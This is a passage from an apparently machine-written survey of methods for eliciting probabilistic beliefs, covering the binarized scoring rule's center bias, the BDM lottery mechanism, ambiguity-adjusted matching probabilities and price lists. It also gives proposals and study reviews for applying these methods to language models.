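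| Gradual feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |

Students who were shown full information about the incentives gave nearly twice as many false reports as those who were shown none. In the full-information group, 85% of students misreported the announced chance at least once, and false reports were off from it by an average of 17 points. Many of these reports showed a *pull to the center*, meaning that they were closer to 50% than the known or believed probability was. False reports toward 50% were almost five times as common with full information as with none, while the frequency of false reports toward the nearer extreme did not differ significantly.

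The payments make it tempting to report a probability closer to 50%. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is Red and raises it by 15 if it is Blue. For someone who is 99% sure of Red, reporting 89% lowers the chance by about 1 point under Red and raises it by 19 under Blue. One student mostly reported 50%, explaining that it guaranteed a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn the computer had picked. Measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported, so it does not explain the misreporting here as it can under the quadratic rule.

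Danz and colleagues compare the groups to estimate what caused the false reports when the announced chance wasn't 50%. They attribute about 38% of these reports to the task itself, since that many occurred even without incentive information. Another 25% disappeared with the calculator, which suggests trouble with compound lotteries. They attribute the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives, such as a wish to have a decent chance of winning in either case. This breakdown is rough because it assumes that the calculator entirely removed the difficulty with compound lotteries, but students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking benefited more from the calculator.

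The feedback group supports part of this account. It is better evidence that the incentives cause false reports than that they pull reports toward the center. The group's false reports began at the level of the group without information and rose by more than half as students learned what their reports earned. Reports toward 50% rose by about 6 points, and reports toward the nearer extreme rose by 12. These figures fit poorly with Danz and colleagues' reading of the increase as further evidence of center bias.

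An announced chance is also a limited test, because a student who sees no incentives can be "truthful" by repeating the number on the screen. The low rate of false reports therefore shows mainly that the students understood the question. Danz and colleagues' later guesses, made after students saw balls drawn from the urn, are less open to this objection. When the correct answer was not close to 50% or to certainty, students with full information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students without it.

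### The lotteries without the question

Danz and colleagues then removed the belief question and had 162 participants choose one of 11 pairs of tickets for an $8 prize. In one pair, the red ticket had a 96% chance of winning and the blue ticket a 36% chance. Each pair corresponded to a report under the binarized rule, and participants knew the probability that the red ticket would be the one that counted.

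When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 50.6% of participants chose a pair that corresponded to a report closer to 50%, and 19.8% chose one closer to 0, so at most 29.6% chose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the chance was 30%, 38.3% chose a pair closer to 50% and 18.5% chose one closer to 0, so at most 43.2% chose the best pair. Unlike the students who reported beliefs, these participants were not told how to do best.

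Danz and colleagues call a procedure *behaviorally incentive compatible* if its incentives lead real people to report truthfully. They propose two conditions, which they consider weak:

- Information about the incentives should increase truthful reporting.
- When people choose among the incentives alone, most should pick the option that theory identifies as best.

The binarized rule fails both tests of its incentives. Danz and colleagues also ran the first test on the quadratic rule, which also failed. When the announced chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false if subjects saw the incentives and 25.6% if they didn't.

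These findings are consistent with the favorable results, since the binarized rule can be more accurate than the quadratic rule even if both work better when subjects don't see the numbers. Part of the problem is that the binarized rule, like the quadratic rule it is based on, penalizes small errors only lightly. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision in exchange for stronger incentives. For example, if a theory predicts that someone will act once a probability passes 30%, an experimenter could ask only whether the subject believes it is above 30%.

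Hiding the numbers is the easier remedy and produced the best data, but it relies on subjects trusting an assurance. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this, since the purpose of paying subjects was to give them a reason to tell the truth.

### A conclusion that changed with the instructions

To test whether center bias matters for research, Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund on gender and competition. Participants added numbers under a time limit, first for a fixed payment per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament where only the winner earned money. They then chose one of the two schemes for another round. The original study found that men entered the tournament more often than equally skilled women, partly because men were more confident of winning.

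Danz and colleagues ran the new version online with students in California and used the binarized rule to elicit beliefs about rank. One group of 74 saw no quantitative information about the incentives, and another of 68 saw the chances of winning for each possible report.

Without the information, men gave themselves a 15-point higher chance of ranking first than women with the same performance did. Men were also 26 points more likely to enter the tournament. Adjusting for confidence reduced that gap to 15 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A researcher would conclude, as in 2007, that confidence explains part of the gap in entry.

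With the information, the confidence gap between men and women was only 4 points and not significant. The gap in entry into the competition was 36 points before adjusting for confidence and 38 after. A researcher with only these data would conclude that men and women are equally confident and that women enter less often because they like competition less.

Center bias can produce this reversal because the men's beliefs were further from the center and had further to move. However, the samples are small. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could explain the difference. Other evidence favors the version without incentive information. A separate study of 263 people, which paid participants for guessing their rank correctly, also found that women were less confident and that confidence explained part of the gap in entry.

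### Replications

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the center bias. Their reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it adds no new subjects.

A later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular elicitation methods discourage truthful reports. Its archive, *Data and Code for: Evaluating behavioral incentive compatibility* (2024), draws on four experiments, including those by Hossain and Okui and by Erkal and colleagues.

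An independent test with new subjects has not yet produced a useful result. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to have 140 conference participants predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, with and without incentive information, and choose among the bare lotteries. Only eight people took part, and the study's registry entry gives no results.

### Running the treatments on a language model

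Nobody appears to have published results from running these treatments on a language model. The closest work, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compares the beliefs a model reports under a proper scoring rule with its decisions.

The experiment would be cheap to run. A researcher could ask a model the urn question in separate context windows, changing only the passage about incentives. One version would state only that an accurate report gives the best chance of the prize. Another would add a table of the chances of winning under Red and Blue, and a third would also list the overall chance for each combination of belief and report. To test gradual feedback, the researcher would have to keep all the rounds in one context window.

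Copying the announced chance is a bigger problem with language models than with students. A model that repeats it in every version would leave no false reports to compare. The researcher could say that the computer picks the Red Urn if a hundred-sided die shows more than 37, which makes the answer 63% without printing it. Using chances that don't appear in the Pittsburgh study would also help, since that study may be in the model's training data. Because 60 runs of one model are not equivalent to 60 students, the researcher would need to vary the wording and test several models before generalizing.

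The binarized rule requires only that the subject prefer winning the prize to losing, a weaker condition than the quadratic rule's. But if a model is indifferent to a prize described in a prompt, u(prize) − u(nothing) is zero, and every report is equally good. The researcher could instruct the model to maximize its chance of winning, but the experiment would then test whether the model can follow that instruction rather than whether the prize motivates it.

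A prize the model can use would be more convincing, such as five extra searches if it wins and none if it loses. Because the prize is fixed, it wouldn't matter that a sixth search may be worth less than a fifth. But the event should be unrelated to the assignment. If the model is reporting the chance that its current source contains the answer, extra searches are worth more when the source doesn't contain it, which puts the model in the farmer's position.

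If the model made more false reports when it saw the table, and those reports moved toward 50%, it would be failing the first condition in the same way as the students. If its reports improved when the prompt supplied the overall chances, that would suggest it had trouble with the arithmetic. Reasoning mode might also improve the reports, so the researcher should run each version with it on and off. If many reports were false even without incentive information, the question itself would be the likely cause.

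If the model's reports did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might be reporting truthfully or ignoring the incentives. Researchers can check by replacing the rule with one that rewards exaggeration, such as the earlier payment of ten cents for every point placed on the correct urn. A model that responds to incentives should then report 100% for the more likely urn. If it still reports 63%, the binarized rule was not the reason it reported truthfully.

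The bare lotteries would help to locate a failure. If a model chooses the best pair of tickets but distorts its report when asked for a belief, it can find the best option, and the problem is how it answers questions about probability. Later experiments on models directly examine this gap between choosing and reporting. If the model reports truthfully but chooses poor tickets, its accurate reports probably come from habit or copying, and the researcher shouldn't expect the rule to produce truthful reports about events whose probabilities haven't been stated.

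The binarized rule has little benefit in training, where there is no risk aversion to correct. Drawing a random number to decide between a reward of 1 and 0 only adds noise. For a truthful report of 80%, the average reward is the same as under the quadratic rule, but the variance is more than twice as large.

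## Matching probabilities and exchangeable events

A scoring rule requires the subject to understand how the number they report affects their payment. An experimenter can instead ask the subject to compare two bets. In the urn experiment, the subject would say what known chance of winning $8 is as good to them as a bet that pays $8 if the urn is Red. Economists call that chance the subject's *matching probability* for Red.

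### The lottery mechanism

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published the original mechanism in 1964 to find the lowest price someone would accept for a lottery ticket. The seller names a price and the experimenter draws a random offer. If the offer is higher than the named price, the ticket sells for the amount of the offer. Naming a higher price can't raise the offer, so exaggerating only risks losing a sale the seller would have wanted. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, traces the version for beliefs to DuCharme and Donnell in 1973 and Karni in 2009. The economist David Grether worked on a similar method between those years.

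For the urn, it works as follows:

1. The subject names a chance, m.
2. The computer draws a chance, r, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely.
3. If r is higher than m, the subject plays a lottery that pays $8 with chance r.
4. Otherwise, the subject gets a bet that pays $8 if the urn is Red.

Suppose the subject believes that Red has an 80% chance. If they name 70% and the computer draws 75%, they play a 75% lottery when they could have had the 80% bet. If they name 90% and the computer draws 85%, they get the 80% bet when they could have had an 85% lottery. If the draw falls outside the gap between the number they name and 80%, they get the same result as they would from naming 80%. Naming 80% is therefore at least as good as naming any other number, whatever the computer draws.

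To find the overall chance of winning, write p for the belief. The subject gets the bet with probability m and wins it with probability p, which contributes mp. The lotteries contribute the sum of all chances r between m and 1, which is (1 − m²)/2. The total is

W = mp + (1 − m²)/2.

The slope in m is p − m, so W is highest at m = p. Rearranging gives

W = (1 + p²)/2 − (m − p)²/2.

Under the lottery mechanism, when an event has probability p = 0.8, a subject who reports 80% wins 82% of the time. Reporting 70% lowers this to 81.5%, and reporting 50% lowers it to 77.5%. A false report m reduces the chance of winning by (m − p)²/2, half the reduction under the binarized scoring rule.

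Sun lists three assumptions behind the mechanism. The subject must judge bets only by their probability of winning, prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, and have no other stake in the event. As with the binarized rule, the subject's attitude to risk doesn't matter. The main practical difficulty is explaining the procedure, and Sun found that subjects who misunderstood it gave more false reports.

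A version with a clock is easier to explain. The clock shows a known chance of winning that rises from zero, and the subject competes with a robot that drops out at a random point, r. If the subject drops out first, they play the lottery with chance r. If the robot drops out first, they get the bet on Red. The subject should drop out when the clock reaches their belief. However, when the robot drops out first, the experimenter learns only that the belief is higher than r. For a subject who would drop out at 80%, this happens in 80% of rounds. Experimenters can also find the matching probability with the kind of list that Healy recommends.

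### When the chances are unknown

The mechanism finds the known chance that the subject considers as good as the bet. This chance equals the subject's belief only if they treat known and unknown chances alike, and many people treat them differently.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes the urn of 90 balls that Daniel Ellsberg used to make this point in 1961. Thirty balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black has a probability below one third, and the second implies the same for yellow, but black and yellow together have a probability of exactly two thirds. Economists call this preference for bets with known chances *ambiguity aversion*.

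Suppose a subject considers a bet that a candidate will win an election as good as a lottery with a 42% chance of winning, and values a bet that the candidate will lose the same way. The two matching probabilities add up to 0.84. Beliefs about a win and a loss should add up to 1, so at least one of these probabilities is not the subject's belief. The missing 0.16 measures how much the subject dislikes the unknown chances.

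The experimenter can't simply add the 0.16 back. If the subject marks down both bets equally, the belief is 50%, but the subject may not have a single belief. In one theory of ambiguity aversion, *maxmin expected utility*, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favorable one. A range from 42% to 58% would produce the same answers, because the worst case for the bet on a win is 42% and the worst case for the bet on a loss is 100% − 58% = 42%.

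*Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) presents a test for such ranges. In a simple version, the subject chooses among three tickets. The first has a 50% chance of paying if the candidate wins, the second has a 50% chance of paying if the candidate loses, and the third has a 25% chance of paying in either case. A subject who believes that a win has a 50% chance values all three at 25%. The subject with the range values each of the first two at 0.5 × 42% = 21% and takes the third. The experimenter then varies the odds to see how far this preference extends. In a small laboratory experiment, participants perceived almost as much ambiguity about the German stock market, and about another player's choice in a game, as about an Ellsberg urn, so matching probabilities can be misleading for ordinary events too.

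### Measuring the attitude without knowing the belief

With an urn, an experimenter can often assume that subjects consider the unknown colors equally likely. An election has no such symmetry, so a low matching probability could reflect a low belief or a strong dislike of ambiguity. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem with three events, exactly one of which must happen. The experimenter elicits a matching probability for each event and for each pair of events.

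The table gives an invented example. The experimenter sees only the last column.

| Event | Belief | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Narrow win | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Big win | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Loss or narrow win | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Loss or big win | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Narrow or big win | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The beliefs in the three single events must add up to 1, so they average 1/3. The beliefs in the pairs must average 2/3, because each event belongs to two of the three pairs. These averages are the same whatever the subject believes, so any difference between them and the average matching probabilities reflects the subject's attitude to ambiguity.

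Write s for the average matching probability of the single events and c for that of the pairs. The index of ambiguity aversion is

b = 1 − c − s.

In the example, s is 0.303 and c is 0.537, so b = 0.16, the same shortfall as before. The index is zero for someone who treats known and unknown chances alike, and negative for someone who prefers unknown chances.

The other index measures *insensitivity*, the tendency to treat all uncertain events as if they were closer to fifty-fifty:

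a = 3 × [1/3 − (c − s)].

In the example, a = 0.30, so the matching probability rises by only 0.7 points for each point of belief. Someone with a = 1 would give pairs of events the same average matching probability as single events.

Insensitivity explains why the big win has a matching probability slightly above the belief. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) found this pattern with bets on stock indices, where people avoided ambiguity for likely gains and sought it for unlikely ones. Insensitivity also seems to matter outside the laboratory, since *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* found that more insensitive people were less likely to own stocks or a private business.

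If matching probabilities rise in a straight line with belief, the two indices are enough to recover the beliefs:

p = [m − (a − b)/2] / (1 − a).

For the loss, this gives (0.42 − 0.07) / 0.7 = 0.50. The formula removes the effect of disliking unknown chances, which the correction by Offerman and colleagues leaves in. But if the line is curved, the recovered beliefs will be wrong, even though the indices still describe the average attitude. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) later improved the indices so that they hold under all the popular theories of ambiguity.

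The method needs six matching probabilities instead of one. It also needs at least three events, so an experimenter interested only in whether the candidate wins has to split either the win or the loss into narrower events.

### Splitting the outcomes instead

Another way to deal with ambiguity aversion is to leave out the known chances. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, Baillon (2008) calls two events exchangeable if the subject doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them. A subject who doesn't care which of two events pays $10 considers them equally likely.

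To find the median of a subject's beliefs about tomorrow's highest temperature, the experimenter offers a choice between $10 if it is above 20°C and $10 if it isn't, then moves the threshold until the subject is indifferent. The subject now gives each side a probability of one half, so the threshold is the median. The experimenter next splits the range below the median into two parts that the subject finds equally attractive to bet on, and does the same with the range above it. This gives the quartiles, with a probability of one quarter in each part, and further splits give eighths.

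Both bets in each choice depend on the same temperature, so a dislike of betting on the weather affects them equally. In Baillon's experiment, the method avoided *source dependence*, which is a preference for betting on some kinds of events because of how they come about. But the results showed that additivity might fail, so the probabilities of the parts may not add up to the probability of the whole. An experimenter can check additivity by offering a choice between a bet on the middle two quarters and a bet on the outer two. A subject who considers all four quarters equally likely should be indifferent.

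A further weakness is that each answer determines the next question. If the subject puts the median in the wrong place, both quartiles will be wrong as well. A subject who understands the procedure can also gain by lying. Suppose the subject gives these probabilities to tomorrow's temperature:

| Below 18°C | 18 to 20°C | 20 to 22°C | Above 22°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 17% | 35% |

The experimenter asks the subject to bet on "above" or "below" 20°C, then raises the threshold to 22°C if the subject bets on "above" or lowers it to 18°C if the subject bets on "below". One of the two choices, picked at random, will count. A truthful subject bets on "above 20", with a 52% chance, and then on "below 22", with a 65% chance, for an average of 58.5%. A subject who falsely chooses "below 20" has only a 48% chance on that bet, but the next question offers "above 18", with an 80% chance. The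 average is 64%, so lying gives the subject a better chance of winning. The experimenter can prevent this by fixing all the questions in advance, but must then ask many more of them.

### Asking a language model

Asking many more questions is a small cost with a language model. To measure a model's matching probability for a candidate's win, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a series of known chances, such as every five points from 5% to 95%.
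2. For each one, ask the model to choose between $10 if the candidate wins and $10 with the known chance. Use a new context window for every question.
3. List the bet on the candidate first in half of the windows and the lottery first in the other half.
4. Ask each version many times, for example 50.
5. At each known chance, calculate how often the model chooses the lottery, averaging the two orders. Treat a rate of 50% as indifference.
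6. Repeat the procedure for a loss and add the two matching probabilities.

If the model chooses the lottery 30% of the time when the lottery offers a 60% chance of winning, and 80% of the time when the chance is 65%, a straight line between the two points reaches 50% at a chance of 62%, which is the estimated matching probability. With 100 answers at each point, a choice rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The choice rate rises by 10 points for each point of winning chance, so the matching probability has a standard error of about half a point.

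Using both orders matters most near indifference, where the content of the options gives the model little reason to prefer either. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models play a game in which each player chooses one of two letters and tries to outguess the other. In reasoning mode, all six models favored the letter listed first, choosing it in 61% to 82% of answers. When the prompt told them how often to choose each letter, they chose the first in 47% to 50% of answers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 models and found that the order of risky options affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Researchers shouldn't rely on that finding for close choices, because models in reasoning mode favored the first option in the letter game.

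Averaging over both orders of the options cancels a bias toward one position if the bias is equally strong in each order. But a model that always picks the first option would then choose the lottery 50% of the time on average, whatever the lottery's known chance of winning. The researcher should therefore check that the model rarely chooses the lottery when that chance is 5% and nearly always chooses it when the chance is 95%.

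More capable models may need more closely spaced chances. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred beliefs from models' answers to 16 kinds of question and examined how the models' choices changed with those beliefs. Weaker models chose noisily, while stronger ones came closer to switching at a single threshold. If a model switches completely between 60% and 65%, the researcher knows only that the matching probability lies between them, and should ask again at 61%, 62% and so on.

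The researcher may also want to compare the matching probability with the number the model states in a separate window. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, average five answers to the probability question and calculate how large a difference random sampling alone would produce. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, a new answer will typically differ from an average of five by about 4.4 points even when nothing has changed.

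Reasoning mode complicates the comparison because a model may write "the candidate has about a 60% chance" and then compare that figure with the lottery. Its matching probability will then equal its stated probability, and the choices will add no separate evidence about its belief. Running the protocol with reasoning on and off would show how much the results depend on this step. When a model skips it, its choices may respond to things that have no bearing on the event. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) reports an investment experiment in which irrelevant images with a positive mood made models 16.8 points more likely to choose a risky asset but hardly changed their stated probabilities.

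The exchangeability method needs a different set of questions:

1. Choose a numerical outcome, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, and a fixed series of thresholds.
2. At each threshold, ask the model to choose between $10 if the temperature is above it and $10 if it isn't, with new windows, both orders and repeated samples as before.
3. Take the threshold at which the model chooses each side half the time as the median.
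4. Find the quartiles in the same way, by splitting the range on each side of the median.
5. Offer the middle two quarters against the outer two, and check that the choice rate is close to 50%.

With separate context windows, the model can't see how its earlier answers led to the current question. Errors in the median still carry over to the quartiles, so the researcher should use more samples to estimate the median than the other quantiles. The prompts also contain no probability for the model to copy or compare. For a yes-or-no event such as the election, the researcher can ask about the candidate's margin of victory and work out the probability that the margin is above zero.

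### What models do with known and unknown chances

Several studies have given models choices like Ellsberg's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a gamble with a known 50% chance and an urn with unknown contents. Most of the models chose the known gamble almost every time, far more often than people usually do. The models the paper names are small open ones, such as Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1. A choice rate near 100% also doesn't show how strong the preference is, because a model could choose this way whether its matching probability for the unknown urn was 49% or 10%. Ellsberg's urns are also a textbook example, so the models may have learned the typical human answer from their training data.

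*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) included an Ellsberg question among six preference questions. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers overall. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six, and the later Claude 3 Opus to four. If human-like answers include ambiguity aversion, greater capability wouldn't necessarily make matching probabilities a better measure of belief. But these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* tended to choose more rationally.

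In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (July 2026), Helzner measured how closely models' choices follow expected utility. Helzner assumed that a model chooses option i with a probability proportional to exp(α × EUᵢ), where EUᵢ is the option's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is zero, the model chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the option with the highest expected utility more reliably.

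In *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by then, on 30 urn gambles that paid between $0 and $3. Eight gambles used urns with fully known contents, twelve gave only limits such as "at least" or "at most" for some colors, and the other ten were even more ambiguous. The models first wrote an assessment of each gamble, then chose from menus of two to four gambles. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

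GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. At these values, if two gambles differed by 0.02 in expected utility, GPT-4o would choose the better one about 90% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 74% at 1.5. The estimated slope was −38 per unit of temperature, with a 90% interval from −72 to −10. Some decline is unsurprising, since a higher temperature makes every choice more random. For Claude, the estimates moved up and down between 53 and 85, and the interval for the slope ran from −52 to 20, so it is unclear whether temperature had an effect.

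A model with a high α may still be ambiguity averse. Helzner's method estimates the model's beliefs from the same choices, so a model that avoids ambiguous urns looks like one that follows expected utility but is pessimistic about those urns. Helzner says the study can't separate the two. Matching probabilities for a color and its complement could separate them, because a model that is pessimistic about one color should be optimistic about its complement, while ambiguity aversion lowers both matching probabilities.

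No published study appears to have elicited matching probabilities for events from a language model. The closest is *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used verbal descriptions of probability instead of events. Models chose between a known chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words, such as "likely to win $100". The known chances ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. Wang and colleagues sampled each choice 256 times and found the known chance at which the model chose each option half the time.

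The table compares some of these switch points, in percent, with the numbers people gave for the same phrases in an earlier study.

| Phrase | People's stated number | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Likely | 80 | 65.0 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| Possible | 60 | 55.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain | 50 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Not likely | 20 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

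Values below 5% mean that the model usually chose the lottery even at the lowest chance offered. GPT-5-Mini, for example, usually chose a 5% chance of $100 over a "possible" $100. Wang and colleagues call the models' values broadly consistent with the human ones, but in this table only the values for "almost certain" and the order of the phrases fit that description.

People's numbers for "likely" and "not likely" add up to 100%, while GPT-5-Mini's switch points add up to about 53% and Gemini's to 48%. Strong ambiguity aversion would produce such low sums. The models may instead read the phrases as lower probabilities, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) makes this less plausible. When asked for numbers, the models in that study largely followed human usage and gave almost the same answer for "even chance" every time. A direct comparison would require asking the same models both kinds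 of question.

The experiment's design could explain part of the gap. The prompt template listed the known lottery first, so a preference for the first option would have lowered every switch point. The models could also see their earlier choices, and their instructions told them not to calculate expected values. With an earlier set of longer phrases, the choice rate sometimes crossed 50% at several points, so there was no single switch point to report. Presenting each choice in a separate context window, with the options in both orders, would remove the first two problems. Replacing the phrases with an event and its complement would show whether the matching probabilities add up to 1.

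## Price lists and where the answers switch

A *price list* finds a matching probability through a series of simple choices. Suppose a subject in the urn experiment knows that the chance of Red is 80% and then sees a red ball, which raises it to about 86%. The experimenter asks the subject to make a choice in each of ten rows. Afterwards, the computer picks one row at random and plays out the subject's choice in it.

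| Row | Bet | Lottery | Choices at a belief of 86% | Choices that switch back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if Red | 10% chance of $8 | Bet | Bet |
| 2 | $8 if Red | 20% chance of $8 | Bet | Bet |
| 3 | $8 if Red | 30% chance of $8 | Bet | Bet |
| 4 | $8 if Red | 40% chance of $8 | Bet | Bet |
| 5 | $8 if Red | 50% chance of $8 | Bet | Bet |
| 6 | $8 if Red | 60% chance of $8 | Bet | Bet |
| 7 | $8 if Red | 70% chance of $8 | Bet | Lottery |
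| 8 | $8 if Red | 80% chance of $8 | Bet | Bet |
| 9 | $8 if Red | 90% chance of $8 | Lottery | Lottery |
| 10 | $8 if Red | 100% chance of $8 | Lottery | Lottery |

A subject whose belief is 86% switches once, between rows 8 and 9, so the experimenter learns that the belief lies between 80% and 90%. Narrowing that range requires more rows.

The choices in the last column don't fit any belief. Taking the lottery in row 7 implies a belief of at most 70%, and taking the bet in row 8 implies at least 80%. The belief is between 80% and 90% if row 7 was a slip, or between 60% and 70% if row 8 was. Counting the seven bets would put it between 70% and 80%, which would require both choices to be slips.

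As with the lottery mechanism, a false answer can only hurt the subject, who gets the worse option if the computer picks that row. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) shows that this makes the list incentive compatible for anyone who never picks a payment that is worse in some rows and better in none. Unlike the binarized rule, the list doesn't require the subject to combine two chances of winning into one. But the argument can fail if people treat the ten rows as one large gamble.

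### Lists against the other methods

Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, compared a list with the quadratic rule and the lottery mechanism. A die selected one of two cups with equal chances. The Red Cup held two red marbles and one blue, and the Blue Cup held one red and two blue. Subjects saw some marbles drawn from the selected cup, each put back before the next draw, and then reported how likely it was to be the Red Cup. If the only marble drawn was red, the correct answer is two thirds.

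The list had steps of ten percentage points and a $2 prize. According to the instructions in Holt and Smith's appendix, subjects then picked the exact percentage from a menu in the row where they switched. Subjects under the quadratic rule instead saw a table of the payments for all 101 possible reports, in which moving from 80% to 81% changed the payments by one to three cents.

The list produced more correct answers and smaller average errors than either other method. Since the lottery mechanism has the same incentives as the list, its larger errors suggest a problem with how it is presented. The experiment can't show whether the list made reports more truthful or helped subjects work out the probability, because either would bring answers closer to the correct one.

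In *Belief elicitation and learning*, Holt (2026) argues that economists should stop repairing the quadratic rule. He calls correcting reports and using the binarized rule "band-aid fixes" and recommends choice menus, which he considers easy to understand.

The list had less of an advantage in a newer experiment. In the lecture slides for *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy describes a study with Kagel in which 122 people used a list and 122 used the binarized rule. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 91.7% of list users and 96.6% of binarized-rule users gave the correct probability. When the correct answer was 50%, the figures were 91.5% and 84.8%. Only 69.2% of list users were correct when they had to report a median, compared with 83.9% of binarized-rule users.

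Subjects also answered in pairs and could discuss their reports in a chat. Eleven pairs using the binarized rule talked about trying out numbers in its payoff calculator, mostly when they didn't know the answer, compared with one pair using the list. The list may therefore distract people less, even if it isn't always more accurate.

### Switching more than once

Most of the evidence on multiple switching comes from lists that measure attitudes to risk. In the usual version, subjects choose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of ten rows, and the chance of the better prize rises from row to row. *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists* (Bruner, 2007) found that 13.3% of subjects switched more than once in one format and 25.8% in another. The rates fell to 2.3% and 6.7% when the experimenter first read out a script stressing that only one decision would determine earnings,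 which suggests that much of the multiple switching comes from misunderstanding the task.

Yu, Zhang and Zuo, in *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, also reduced multiple switching with a nudge, and the quality of decisions improved. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann write in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* that never switching can also be a warning sign. On the urn list, a subject who takes the bet in every row has turned down a guaranteed $8 in row 10. Jack and colleagues also found, in data from South Africa, that row order affected answers enough to distort conclusions about what people wanted.

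Researchers can discard inconsistent subjects, but this wastes data and may leave an unrepresentative sample. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2014) kept inconsistent subjects, pooling almost 8,000 people from 54 studies and using a statistical model that allows for mistakes. *How to deal with inconsistent choices on multiple price lists* (2019) uses inconsistency as information about how precisely the list measured each person.

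Another solution is software that allows only one switch, but this hides confusion because even a subject who clicks at random looks consistent. Without the restriction, random clicks on ten separate rows have only an 11 in 1,024 chance of producing a pattern that fits some belief.

Another problem with risk lists is that the usual method converts a switch point into a risk attitude by assuming a formula for utility, which may be wrong. In *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) gave 72 subjects a forced list. The usual method classed about 69% of them as risk averse, but in a separate test that assumed no particular utility curve, only 30% of choices fitted risk aversion. The urn list doesn't need a utility formula because both options offer the same $8.

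### One list or separate questions

People may answer a row differently when they can see the other rows. Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated decisions*, tested this with a 20-row list about risk. One group knew that only row 14 would count, so they had no reason to lie there. Another group knew that the computer would randomly pick which row counted. If random payment is incentive compatible, both groups should make the same choices in row 14.

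When all the rows were on one screen, paying subjects for one randomly chosen row made them switch later. The difference disappeared when Brown and Healy put each row on a separate screen in random order. They argue that a list encourages people to make one large decision about where to switch. Each group had only 60 to 63 subjects, and Healy notes that the experiment doesn't show whether the separate screens or the random order removed the difference.

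Separate screens also led to more multiple switching. Healy doesn't see this as a drawback, arguing that the list had created "false consistency" by making it easy to give orderly answers. But Eckel and colleagues, whom Healy quotes, regretted scrambling the rows in a study of the working poor because the answers were more variable. For experiments with people, Healy still recommends a single list, since asking 100 separate questions is rarely practical.

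*Why choice lists increase risk taking* (Freeman and Mayraz, 2018) found that people took more risk when a choice appeared in a list than when it appeared alone, even if they knew in advance which choice would count. Freeman and Mayraz suggest that people are unsure what they want and find out by considering the other rows. If so, answers from a list may be better informed than answers to single questions.

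The range of the rows can matter for a similar reason. In Brown and Healy's experiment, showing the whole list seemed to move switch points toward the middle, although the effect was not quite statistically significant. Such a tendency would pull reports toward 50% on a list from 0 to 100%, but toward 75% on a list from 50% to 100%.

Ending the questions at a subject's first switch saves time but gives the subject a reason to lie, as *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows. Suppose a subject believes Red has a 50% chance, and the computer will pick at random one of the rows the subject has answered. A truthful subject switches to the lottery when it offers 60%, and wins with an average chance of 51.7%. Betting on Red until the lottery offers 100% raises this to 55%. This strategy is best for any belief above zero, so the switch point would not distinguish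 between those beliefs.

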